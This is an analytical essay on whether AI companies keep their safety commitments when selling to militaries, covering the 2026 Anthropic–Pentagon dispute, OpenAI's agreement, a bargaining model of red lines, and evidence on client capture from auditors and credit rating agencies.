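# How selling AI to governments and militaries erodes or preserves safety commitments

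## Why AI companies work for governments and what they promise

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI build some of the most capable AI models and sell them to governments, businesses and the public. Their American customers include the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that national security agencies use the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, among other tasks.

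The same companies have promised to limit what people do with their models. A safety commitment is a stated limit on what a company will build, release or allow. A red line is a limit the company says it will keep whatever the price or pressure. Anthropic set two for the US military, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. Armed forces put unusual strain on such promises because a defence ministry can be a powerful customer, meaning one that can do a supplier more harm than the loss of the sale. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal to give up its red lines by designating the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government work.

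### Four forms of commitment

Public principles are the loosest form of promise. Google used to rule out technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", a pledge quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). A usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with a company's models, is more specific. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" use until 2024.

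A contract clause binds one named customer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a clause that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The fourth form is a technical control. OpenAI serves the Pentagon only from the cloud and runs classifiers, programs that screen what goes in and out of the model, so it can check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines. Together, such controls form a safety stack.

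These forms differ most in who can undo them. A company can withdraw a principle or rewrite a usage policy on its own. It needs the customer's signature to change a contract clause, and it has a remedy if the customer breaks the clause (OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement). A technical control does not depend on the customer's good faith, but it works only while the company runs the system, and engineers can loosen it without outsiders noticing. The same red line can appear in all four forms, and it can disappear from one while remaining in the others.

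OpenAI says some rivals weakened their technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, and it argues that its own layered approach protects better. It made this comparison while defending its own deal, and it did not name the rivals or give evidence about them. Even so, a published usage policy is weaker than one backed by controls that enforce it.

### How the Pentagon buys frontier AI

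On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes built on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, according to its notice of the award, which the contract-tracking site HigherGov reproduces. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that even the full $200 million equaled only 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI then claimed. The direct income does little to explain why the companies wanted the work, but the prototypes became the basis for tools that the Pentagon later put on its classified networks.

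Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Standard rules supply most of the terms in an ordinary federal purchase, but contracting officials write the terms they think necessary in an other transaction agreement, which helps the Pentagon attract companies that would otherwise stay away. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, also reports that these agreements weaken oversight of contractors' costs and that many buyers switch to standard contracts once production begins. The freedom to write terms matters for safety commitments because it makes a supplier's usage limits negotiable. Brianna Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* notes that the administration accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions in July 2025.

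Models also reach military staff by other routes. The July 2025 announcement mentioned an Army workspace run on another company's software and Maven Smart System, a platform with embedded AI models. GenAI.mil, a staff-wide portal, offered Google's Gemini before the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). OpenAI told Axios that moving into work on classified networks would require a new or modified agreement (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

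The all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the customer use the system for anything the law allows, became contentious in those separate terms. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) explained that this holds AI to the same legal standard as any use of force, not a higher one.

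Data brokers sell location and financial records on Americans, and an agency can legally buy, pool and analyse them, as Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. A supplier can object to this if its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, but not if the contract has only an all-lawful-uses clause. Such a clause also moves the job of managing risk from the company to the government, as the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* observes. OpenAI, however, accepted one together with other restrictions.

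The main events run as follows.

- 2018: Google's contract for Project Maven, which applied machine learning to military imagery, sets staff against management, as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) recounts. In October Microsoft keeps its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract despite objections from some employees.
- November 2024: Fortune (2024) reports that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all begun with more restrictive positions, now seek military work.
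- 2025: Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance.
- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces the four prototype agreements.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- 26–27 February 2026: Anthropic refuses to give up its two red lines, and OpenAI agrees terms for classified networks.
- 4 March 2026: Anthropic receives the letter confirming its designation, as Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, announced the next day.
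- May 2026: The Pentagon signs classified-network deals with eight companies, Anthropic not among them, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.
- June 2026: President Trump signs a memorandum directing agencies to make sure that no company can block their use of AI they depend on.
- August–October 2026: A federal judge in California finds that the Pentagon acted illegally. An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation on 25 September, and Anthropic asks for a rehearing on 13 October.

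### The case for working from inside

Some of the reasons companies give for selling to the military have nothing to do with safety commitments. Amodei writes about defending democracies against autocratic adversaries. OpenAI says that the armed forces need strong models, and that it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies. The inside-influence strategy is instead based on the claim that a company working for a powerful institution can make that institution's conduct safer than it would be with another supplier.

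Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made an early version of the case in 2018. Smith told Cheddar that the company would be "more persuasive if we're engaged than if we withdraw". In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) he added that nobody could expect wise decisions on autonomous weapons if the people who knew the technology best left the conversation. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

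1. The customer will buy AI anyway.
2. A careful supplier is better than a careless one.
3. Presence brings information and trust.
4. Trust brings influence over what the customer does.

The first premise is the easiest to test, and for the Pentagon it has held up well. OpenAI reached its agreement at the end of the week Anthropic refused, and other suppliers followed. By September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Still, the replacement took about seven months, and Rosen cites reports that the Pentagon was relying heavily on Claude in its war with Iran during that time. So a refusal can make things harder for the customer even when it doesn't stop the purchase. These events also don't show what would happen if every leading company refused the same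 use. That would probably slow the Pentagon more, though agencies could turn to open-source models or build their own.

Secrecy makes it hard to test the second premise, which requires comparing what two suppliers let the same customer do. The Intercept had to sue to get about 400 pages of contract documents, and the government blacked out much of what it released, including all of a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment.

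The third premise contains two claims, one about information and one about trust. The claim about information is fairly easy to verify, since the July 2025 agreements provide for each side to brief the other. The claim about trust is more doubtful. Anthropic had been working with federal agencies since before July 2024, yet by 2026 the Pentagon feared that the company might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that two of three appeals judges found this fear reasonable. This is only one relationship, and a badly damaged one, but it shows that long service doesn't guarantee trust once the two sides disagree about a red line.

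Influence is the hardest to establish, because someone would have to show that the supplier changed a customer's decision and that the customer would not have made the same decision anyway. Smith himself claimed less, since he mostly meant a voice in public debate and lawmaking, and a company may not need a military contract for that.

The first premise is also in tension with the fourth. The more easily a customer can replace a supplier, the less leverage the supplier has in arguments about safety, because the customer loses less if it leaves. Defenders of working from inside can reply that influence comes from expertise and good relations and doesn't require a threat to leave. That may be true for technical advice the customer wants, but it is much less convincing for a limit the customer wants removed.

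### Two rival positions

Some critics hold that companies should stay out altogether. Their first reason is corruption. A company that places engineers with a military and builds products around its missions may come to see risks as the military does. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the released contracts had engineers "working in lockstep" with the department and cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. The contracts are good evidence of a close working relationship, but not of whether it changed anyone's judgement.

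The other reason is legitimacy, since a company known for caution lends its reputation to a military programme that outsiders cannot inspect. Under the agreements, the companies also forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors to do the work.

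People who favour abstaining from military sales can argue that it protects the company's own judgement, even if it achieves little when the customer buys elsewhere. They can also argue that a firm with no military income or access doesn't risk losing either when it criticises military AI in public.

The opposite position is that an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide which lawful uses the military makes of AI. Commanders answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, Congress and the courts, but an AI company's unelected board answers to none of them for the conduct of a war. Soldiers also need to know that their tools will work. The White House's June 2026 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), makes this view policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that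 personnel depend on, and to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Read literally, this covers technical controls as well as contract clauses. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for civil liberties.

This is a serious argument, and Amodei granted part of it. During the dispute, he wrote that choosing contractors was the department's "prerogative" (Fortune, 2026). The argument establishes that a company has no authority to make rules for the military. It does not follow that a company must sell on the military's terms, because a government shopping for a product is acting as a buyer, and sellers may ordinarily decline.

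The word "lawful" poses a second difficulty. Rosen points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not statute, so the department can revise it. In Hendrix's interview with Duffy and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh added that the directive sets up a process for senior leaders to approve fully autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Toh and Duffy both want Congress to write rules on privacy, and Toh also wants it to write rules on the use of force. They take democratic control as seriously as Hegseth does, but disagree with him about whether the executive branch's own reading of the law is enough to provide it.

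### Accommodation and capture

All three positions depend on whether a supplier keeps its independent judgement once it has the contract. Accommodation means changing terms or conduct to suit a customer while still judging independently what is safe. Capture means that the customer's interests have replaced the supplier's own judgement on the matters its commitments were meant to govern.

Accommodating a customer and being captured by one can look the same from outside. OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work at first because its safeguards were not ready. It then signed a deal in February 2026 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". OpenAI's published statements are consistent with accommodation, if its engineers had by then satisfied themselves that the safeguards worked, but also with a move towards capture, if the company decided they were ready because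 the customer would not wait.

Capture doesn't require bad faith, since people can sincerely come to believe what their customer needs them to believe. It can also be partial, as when a company defers to the military about surveillance but still refuses to help anyone build a biological weapon. Agreeing with the customer doesn't prove capture, because a company may always have thought that elected governments should settle these questions. Such a company gives up none of its own judgement by signing an all-lawful-uses clause. A company that used to think otherwise has to be able to explain what changed its mind.

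## How a customer can change its supplier

Social scientists have long studied how organisations change the ones they deal with. Their studies cover banks and their regulators, mining companies and their host countries, and a federal agency and the farmers around it. Many of their findings also apply to a company that sells AI to a defence ministry, although the influence sometimes runs in the opposite direction.

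### Dependence

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) developed the theory of resource dependence, which holds that outsiders control an organisation to the extent that they control what it needs to survive. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) explains the idea of power behind it, which comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson: A has power over B when A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere. Two organisations can have power over each other. For example, General Motors once had few places other than Fisher Body to buy car bodies in volume, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors.

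Pfeffer and Salancik's book includes two studies of governments as customers. In one, Israeli managers said how much profit they would give up to invest in a development area created by the government. Managers whose firms made a larger share of their sales to the government were willing to give up more. The other study looked at how American defence contractors replied to women seeking jobs, at a time when the government wanted contractors to hire more women. Contractors that depended more on the government gave more positive replies.

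Both findings are correlations, and firms that already shared the government's aims may have sold more to it. Still, the contractor study suggests that dependence on a customer does not always corrupt a supplier. If resource dependence theory is right, a supplier adopts more of its customer's priorities, whatever they are, so a defence ministry that insisted on strict safeguards could make its suppliers more careful.

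Davis and Cobb also describe how organisations reduce their dependence on others. The simplest way is to keep alternatives, as the Pentagon does by buying from several AI companies. A supplier can limit its own dependence by keeping government work to a small share of its revenue. Organisations can also join associations, form alliances or offer a board seat to the organisation they depend on. The most binding step is to merge. If several AI companies held to the same limit, the customer would have fewer alternatives, though competition law may restrict what rivals can agree.

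The theory explains power in general better than it predicts what one firm will do. Davis and Cobb point out that its evidence on mergers and shared directors came from whole industries, and that a pattern across industries may not hold for the individual firms in them.

### Bargains that weaken

How much each side depends on the other can change after they sign a contract. The economist Raymond Vernon described one way this happens in his book on multinational companies, *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company usually gets good terms at first, because the host country wants its money and skills and the company could still go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions or even seize the property. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A government that still wants new investors has some reason to hold back, since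 they will notice how it treated earlier ones.

An AI company invests less in a single customer than a mining company does, because it can sell the same model to someone else. But it can't easily recover its investment in what it builds for that customer alone, such as a team with security clearances or a version of the model approved for classified networks. The customer also invests money in training people on one company's model and building software around it, which makes a quick switch difficult, as the Pentagon found with Claude. So either side's original terms may weaken, depending on whose investment is harder to use elsewhere.

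### Leaving, objecting and joining

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse through exit, by quitting or buying from somebody else, or through voice, by pressing for change "from within". He argued that voice carries more weight when the listener knows the speaker could leave, but that people who can leave easily may not bother to argue. Loyalty helps by keeping them arguing for longer before they go.

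An AI company can stop selling to a customer or stay and argue with it, and the company's employees can likewise resign or stay and argue with the company. If engineers resign over a military contract, they make it harder for the company to break its safety commitments. If they stay and argue, they may change the contract's terms, but only if managers believe that some of them would otherwise resign.

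Hirschman also described how voice fails among insiders. Some officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's government, where their colleagues came to treat them as the house dissenters. Their objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount, and the doubters could feel that they had done their duty. They also had a reason never to resign, because the worse the policy became, the more they thought the government needed them. A company that tries to influence a customer from the inside can reason the same way and conclude that each bad decision by the customer makes the company's presence more valuable. The company would be better protected against this if it wrote down, before signing a contract, what would make it leave.

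Co-optation means absorbing a critic or outsider into an organisation. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. It needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their allies among the better-off farmers. Selznick found that the colleges and farmers then turned the agency against other federal farm programmes and led it to retreat from its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public hands. Davis and Cobb call this kind of exchange "trading sovereignty for support".

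The outsiders did change a powerful public body, which could give some encouragement to people who favour working from inside, but they brought a local following and friends in Congress that the agency couldn't do without. Selznick contrasted this with a more formal kind of co-optation, in which outsiders get a title and a share of the public responsibility while the organisation keeps the decisions. A safety-minded AI company that its customer can easily replace is more likely to end up in the second position, answering for a military programme it has no power to change.

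### Capture in reverse

The best-known theory in this area, regulatory capture, usually describes firms changing the state. Its classic source is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, seeking subsidies, barriers against new rivals, action against substitute products, and fixed prices.

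One of Stigler's examples is the railways' fight against trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A ProMarket essay published fifty years after Stigler's article criticizes him for overclaiming. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, points out that general interests sometimes defeat special ones.

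Stigler also allowed for the opposite case. He called the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry" and wanted to explain when an industry is "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes". The state can do this because, unlike any company, it has "the power to coerce", which a government can use to blacklist a supplier.

Several of the ways an industry can capture its regulator can also let a government capture its supplier. Regulators may depend on an industry for funds or hope to work in it later, and a supplier's managers may depend on a government in much the same way. Either side may also depend on the other for information. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who warned that an agency may rely on information from regulated firms that it cannot check. An AI company whose model runs on a classified network has this problem in reverse, because its customer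 controls most of what it can learn about how people use the model.

The standard for judging regulatory capture applies less well to suppliers. The book that contains Kwak's chapter defines capture as regulation that repeatedly serves an industry instead of the public because of the industry's deliberate efforts. Kwak concedes that the public interest at the time is often hard to establish. It is harder still when the customer is an elected government, which has a better claim to speak for the public than a company does. A captured supplier has therefore not necessarily harmed the public, so it is better to compare the company's current conduct with its earlier promises.

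### A small bargaining model

Much of this theory fits into a simple model. Suppose a company has promised never to allow a particular use of its AI, and a government customer now demands that use. Five quantities matter:

- **B** is what breaking the limit would cost the supplier, through staff who resign, other customers who leave, and legal liability.
- **V** is the value of the contract to the supplier, including any later work it expects to win.
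- **P** is any further penalty the customer can impose if the supplier refuses.
- **K** is what it would cost the customer to replace the supplier.
- **U** is what the forbidden use is worth to the customer.

If the supplier refuses, it may lose the contract and suffer the penalty, so it keeps its limit when B is greater than V + P. The customer accepts the limit when K is greater than U, because replacing the supplier would cost more than the use is worth. (If no other supplier will allow the use either, K is the cost of building a system in-house, which may be enormous.)

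There are four combinations. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are in millions of dollars. V is 100 and U is 80 in all four.

| Supplier | Customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B = 300, V + P = 100: prefers to refuse | K = 200: prefers to accept the limit | The contract continues with the limit in place |
| B = 300, V + P = 100: prefers to refuse | K = 50: prefers to replace the supplier | The supplier keeps its limit and loses the customer |
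| B = 300, V + P = 350: prefers to give way | K = 50: prefers to replace the supplier | The supplier drops the limit |
| B = 300, V + P = 350: prefers to give way | K = 200: prefers to accept the limit | Bluffing decides |

The top row shows the outcome that the inside-influence strategy needs, which occurs only if the customer would struggle to replace the supplier. When K falls to 50, the supplier still refuses, since it would rather lose 100 than 300. The customer pays 50 to switch and gets a use worth 80, for a net gain of 30. The supplier has kept its promise, but another company now provides the forbidden use. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 came closest to this outcome, although the Pentagon also penalised Anthropic.

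In the third row, the customer can impose a penalty of 250. Refusing would cost the supplier 350, so it drops its limit, accepting a loss of 300 to give the customer something worth only 80. If money were all that mattered, the supplier could offer a discount of 100 to keep its limit, and both sides would be better off. A government that sees the limit as a challenge to its authority may turn down any discount, in which case U was far higher than 80.

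In the last row, each side would rather back down than see the relationship end. If the customer backs down, neither side loses anything. If the supplier backs down, it loses 300 and the customer gains a use worth 80. If neither backs down, the supplier loses 350 and the customer loses 120, because it pays 200 for a replacement that gives it the use worth 80.

Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the supplier thinks the customer will carry out its threat with probability q, it expects to lose 350q on average by holding out and a certain 300 by giving way. It should therefore give way only if q is above 300/350, or about 86 percent. The customer should keep pushing only if it thinks the chance that the supplier will give way is above (K − U)/K, which is 120/200, or 60 percent. If the supplier puts q at 50 percent and the customer puts the chance that the supplier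 will give way at 70 percent, both hold out and get the result each most wanted to avoid.

A company can make its refusal more believable by announcing a red line in public. Staff and other customers will then be angrier if it backs down, so B rises, and once B passes 350 the company is no longer bluffing. The customer can similarly announce that the same rule applies to every supplier, since an exception for one would weaken its position with the others. Either move helps the side that makes it if the other side doesn't respond in kind, but a break becomes more likely when both sides do this.

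Carrying out a threat to bar a supplier also hurts the customer, because it can no longer rely on that supplier. A customer with K = 200 and U = 80 shouldn't do it if only this contract matters. But a government that deals with eight AI companies may punish one to influence the other seven.

The supplier's decision also depends on the chance that a penalty survives in court. If the supplier expects judges to strike down half of all such penalties, a threatened penalty of 250 is worth only 125 on average. V + P is then 225, and a supplier with B = 300 refuses. The litigation over Anthropic's designation therefore affects how seriously other AI companies need to take the next threat.

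Secrecy helps the customer because the supplier loses most of B only if staff, other customers or the public find out that it broke its promise. If the chance of that is 30 percent, a B of 300 shrinks to an expected loss of 90, which is less than the contract's value of 100. The supplier would then drop its limit even if the customer made no threat. This is a reason to worry more about a promise when the contract is classified, even if the company has kept similar promises in its public business.

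### How the balance shifts over time

In the top row, B is 300, V is 100, P is zero, K is 200 and U is 80. If capable rivals appear and K falls to 50, the supplier loses the customer but still has no reason to break its promise. Competition can still weaken the promise indirectly. Once every rival allows the use, employees and customers who object to it have fewer places to go, and they may come to see the use as normal. If B fell to 90 as a result, the supplier would give way for the sake of the contract alone.

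Growth can both weaken and strengthen the supplier's position. Suppose the supplier builds a large defence business, so V rises to 220. Some of the staff who objected have left, and the people hired for the new work don't mind it, so B falls to 200. The supplier would now rather drop its limit than lose the contract, even with no penalty. But the customer has built its own systems around the product, so K has risen to 320. Neither side wants to end the contract, and the outcome again depends on bluffing. The customer should push only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the supplier will give in.

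The supplier is in a much worse position if rivals arrive after it has grown. Suppose other companies make their products compatible with the customer's systems and K drops to 50. The customer can now leave cheaply. The supplier would lose defence business worth 220 by refusing and only 200 by breaking its word, so it gives way. If the rivals had arrived before it grew, when B was 300 and V was 100, it would have refused and lost a smaller contract. This is close to the case of Vernon's mining company, which had the most bargaining power before it dug the mine.

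A penalty can make a supplier drop a limit even if the business itself hasn't changed. With B at 300 and V at 100, the supplier will drop the limit under any credible penalty above 200. War can also give a customer reason to replace its supplier, by making the forbidden use more valuable. If U jumps from 80 to 250 while K stays at 200, even a customer that had accepted the limit for years now has reason to switch.

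For the largest AI companies, the value of the deal (V) may be the supplier's least important consideration, since the Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI was small beside the company's revenue. Hopes of bigger contracts and government goodwill would raise V, but a firm of that size is still more likely to give up a limit because it fears a penalty, or because breaking the limit would now do it little harm, than because it needs the money.

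### What the model leaves out

The model treats each side as a single decision-maker with fixed views. Pfeffer and Salancik describe organisations as coalitions in which some people's goals prevail over others'. In an AI company, the sales team may put V at 500 while the safety team thinks B is incalculable, and the outcome may depend on which team takes part in the decision. B also leaves out conscience. Managers may refuse a use they think is wrong even at a loss, so a full account would have to include the harm they believe they would be doing.

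Its most serious omission is that people's views change. Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken assumptions about the world. He was trying to explain why American financial regulators had sided with banks so often before the 2008 crisis, when many of them seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation served the public. He described three mechanisms:

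- **Identity:** people more readily adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group.
- **Status:** they more readily adopt the views of people they look up to.
- **Relationships:** they more readily adopt the views of people in their social circle.

The laboratory evidence that Kwak collected is strongest on identity and status. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another experiment, researchers called some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players offered the stars more money. These experiments show that group labels and prestige affect behaviour even when they carry no useful information. They don't show how large the effect is over years of professional work, where training, rules and colleagues restrain people.

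Kwak also describes a visit by a new consumer protection agency to a large bank. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." Regulators often place staff inside the largest banks, and AI companies may similarly place engineers with a military customer. Those engineers hear every day about the missions their software helps and seldom meet anyone it might harm. An engineer who comes to feel part of the unit may still believe in the company's red line but start to see each new request as not crossing it.

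In the model, this would appear as a slow fall in B. Suppose B starts at 300 and falls by 10% each year, as objectors leave and everyone else gets used to the work, while V + P stays at 200. After four years B is about 197, which is less than V + P, so the company agrees to something it would once have refused. The customer has made no new threat or offer, and people at the company may not remember ever deciding to change its position.

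The same theory suggests that an AI company might hold out longer if it has a team whose job is to defend the limit, and if that team doesn't work alongside the customer or depend on its approval. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already have strong views about protecting the environment. Before 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect consumers from banks.

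Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because people nearly always have respectable reasons for what they believe. When readers asked how anyone could show that it happens, Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, wrote that he would "completely concede the identification problem". An AI company's managers may come to agree with the military because they have learned more about war, or because they have spent years among people who think that way. Often both will be true, and the managers may not know which mattered more.

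## Evidence from auditors, rating agencies and companies abroad

A client's influence is easier to measure in trades where one supplier judges many clients, some worth much more to it than others. Company auditors and credit rating agencies both work this way. The companies they judge pay them, investors rely on their verdicts, and both insist that payment doesn't affect their judgement. If large clients do get special treatment, they should receive more lenient verdicts than small clients in similar financial condition.

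### Auditors and their largest clients

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 American companies that the six largest accounting firms audited in the 1996 financial year. Even the largest client made up less than 0.2 percent of its accounting firm's business, measured by clients' sales. But local offices negotiate the contracts and sign the reports, and the average client made up about 8 percent of its office's business. An office that loses a big client may have to cut staff and partners' pay, so Reynolds and Francis compared clients by their share of the office's business.

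The study looked at two kinds of decision. One was whether to issue a going-concern report, a public warning that a company may not survive the next year. Of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received one. Clients that made up a larger share of their audit office's business were slightly more likely to get the warning, after allowing for their financial health and other factors. A share ten percentage points larger was associated with an estimated 13 percent or so higher odds, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

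The auditors' other decision was how much freedom to give managers over accruals, the bookkeeping adjustments that separate reported profit from cash received. Managers can use them to make profits look better or steadier. Among 4,952 companies, those that mattered more to their audit office had smaller unexplained accruals, which suggests that auditors were stricter with them. The statistical evidence was much stronger here, but the effect was small. When a company's share was ten percentage points larger, its unexplained accruals were lower by about 0.4 percent of its assets, compared with an average of 8.7 percent.

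Reynolds and Francis attributed both results to the bigger lawsuit and worse publicity an auditor faces if a large client's accounts turn out to be wrong. They noted that a claim for just a 10 percent fall in the market value of a company like General Motors would exceed the annual global revenue of any Big Five firm.

The main weakness of Reynolds and Francis's study is how they measured a client's importance. They had no data on fees, so they estimated each client's share of an office's business from the logarithm of its sales. On that scale, a company with sales of $10 billion counts for less than twice as much as one with $10 million. The measure mostly reflects how few public clients an office has rather than how much any one of them pays. The findings held when they left out offices with fewer than three clients, but that doesn't fix the problem.

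Lim (2016), in *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions*, repeated the study with actual fees, newer data and a newer model of accruals. Auditors appeared to be more lenient on accruals with clients that paid more, and to treat them no differently on going-concern reports. However, Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study that agrees with the original. The American studies give little sign that auditors withhold going-concern warnings from big clients, but leave open whether they are more lenient with them on accruals.

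Francis had sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, when it was considering a ban on auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit. He argued there was no evidence that dependence on large clients' fees made auditors lenient. The energy company Enron collapsed the following year. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, had earned large fees from it for both auditing and consulting. One scandal doesn't refute an average across thousands of companies, but an audit office could be lenient with a few clients without it showing in that average.

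Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, studied the same relationship as the law changed. They looked at modified opinions, which auditors issue when they decline to give accounts a clean report. From 1995 to 2000, individual auditors were less likely to issue them to clients that mattered more to their income. From 2001 to 2004, after China's rules had become friendlier to investors, auditors were more likely to issue them to such clients. One of the changes came in 2003, when the Supreme People's Court set out auditors' liability for investors' losses from false statements. Regulators' penalty records supported the same conclusion.

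This reversal is better evidence for the effect of liability than a comparison of large and small clients at one moment, because it happened within one country and one profession. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of the many other changes in China in those years. The result also holds only for individual auditors. For whole offices, whether the early leniency appeared depended on how Chen, Sun and Wu set up the test. *Client importance and audit quality*, a later paper by Chen, Li and Chi, examined audit adjustments, which Chinese companies do not publish, and found that more important clients got worse audits.

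### Rating agencies and the banks that pay them

A credit rating agency grades the risk that a borrower won't repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three big agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) graded huge numbers of securities that banks built from mortgages and other loans. A bank would pool the loans and divide the pool into slices, called tranches, some of which took losses before others. The bank chose the agencies and typically paid an agency only if that agency issued a rating, so a bank that expected a bad grade could go to another agency.

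Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether banks that brought a rating agency more business got better ratings from it. Their main sample covered 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, with 1,404 deal-agency pairs. They converted each rating into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for it, then averaged this across the deal. Because banks divided their business unevenly (Bank of America brought S&P 76 percent more than it brought Fitch), Efing and Hau could compare the ratings that one bank received from different agencies. They controlled for late payments on the loans, insurance and other signs of risk.

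Rating agencies gave better ratings to deals from banks that brought them more business. Efing and Hau calculate that a one-standard-deviation rise in the business a bank and agency shared was associated with a 41 percent fall in the interest implied by the ratings (an exact conversion from their logarithms gives about 34 percent). On an average deal, the fall is about four hundredths of a percentage point. The relationship appeared at all three agencies. It was stronger for complicated deals with many tranches, and well over twice as strong in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 as in normal years.

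A cruder comparison supports the same conclusion. On average, Moody's rated 33 percent of a deal below its top grade, but only 26 percent when the issuer was among its biggest tenth of clients. Where Efing and Hau had data on late payments, the big clients' loans had worse payment records than average.

The study can detect only ratings that favour some banks over others, so it would miss any rating inflation that benefited every bank equally. Causation may also run the other way, because a bank has reason to bring more business to agencies that already rate it generously. Investors would still be misled, but the agency might not have changed its judgement to please the client. Also, 620 of the 672 deals were European, although a larger sample with poorer risk data gave a similar result.

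Efing and Hau also quote a document from the US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P that shows how commercial pressure could reach the people who set the standards. In a July 2004 memorandum, S&P included its "Client Value Managers", who looked after commercial relationships, in discussions of rating criteria. An AI company would be taking a comparable step if it let the staff who manage a military account help decide which requests its classifiers block.

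### Liability, reputation and what outsiders can see

Liability explains some of the difference between auditing and credit rating. Investors could sue American auditors over bad audits, while courts for years tended to treat ratings as opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech. According to Baghai and Becker's *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, S&P settled with the Justice Department for $1.375 billion in February 2015, but an analyst grading mortgages in 2005 had little reason to expect that.

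Reputation did not restrain the agencies much either. Efing and Hau cite several theories of why it might fail. Some investors trust ratings without checking them, and others want high ratings because regulators treat highly rated assets more favourably. A few large issuers also bring in much of the business, so losing one reduces revenue immediately, while any harm to reputation comes later. During a boom, an agency's reputation may not suffer at all, because few loans default and nobody finds out which ratings were wrong.

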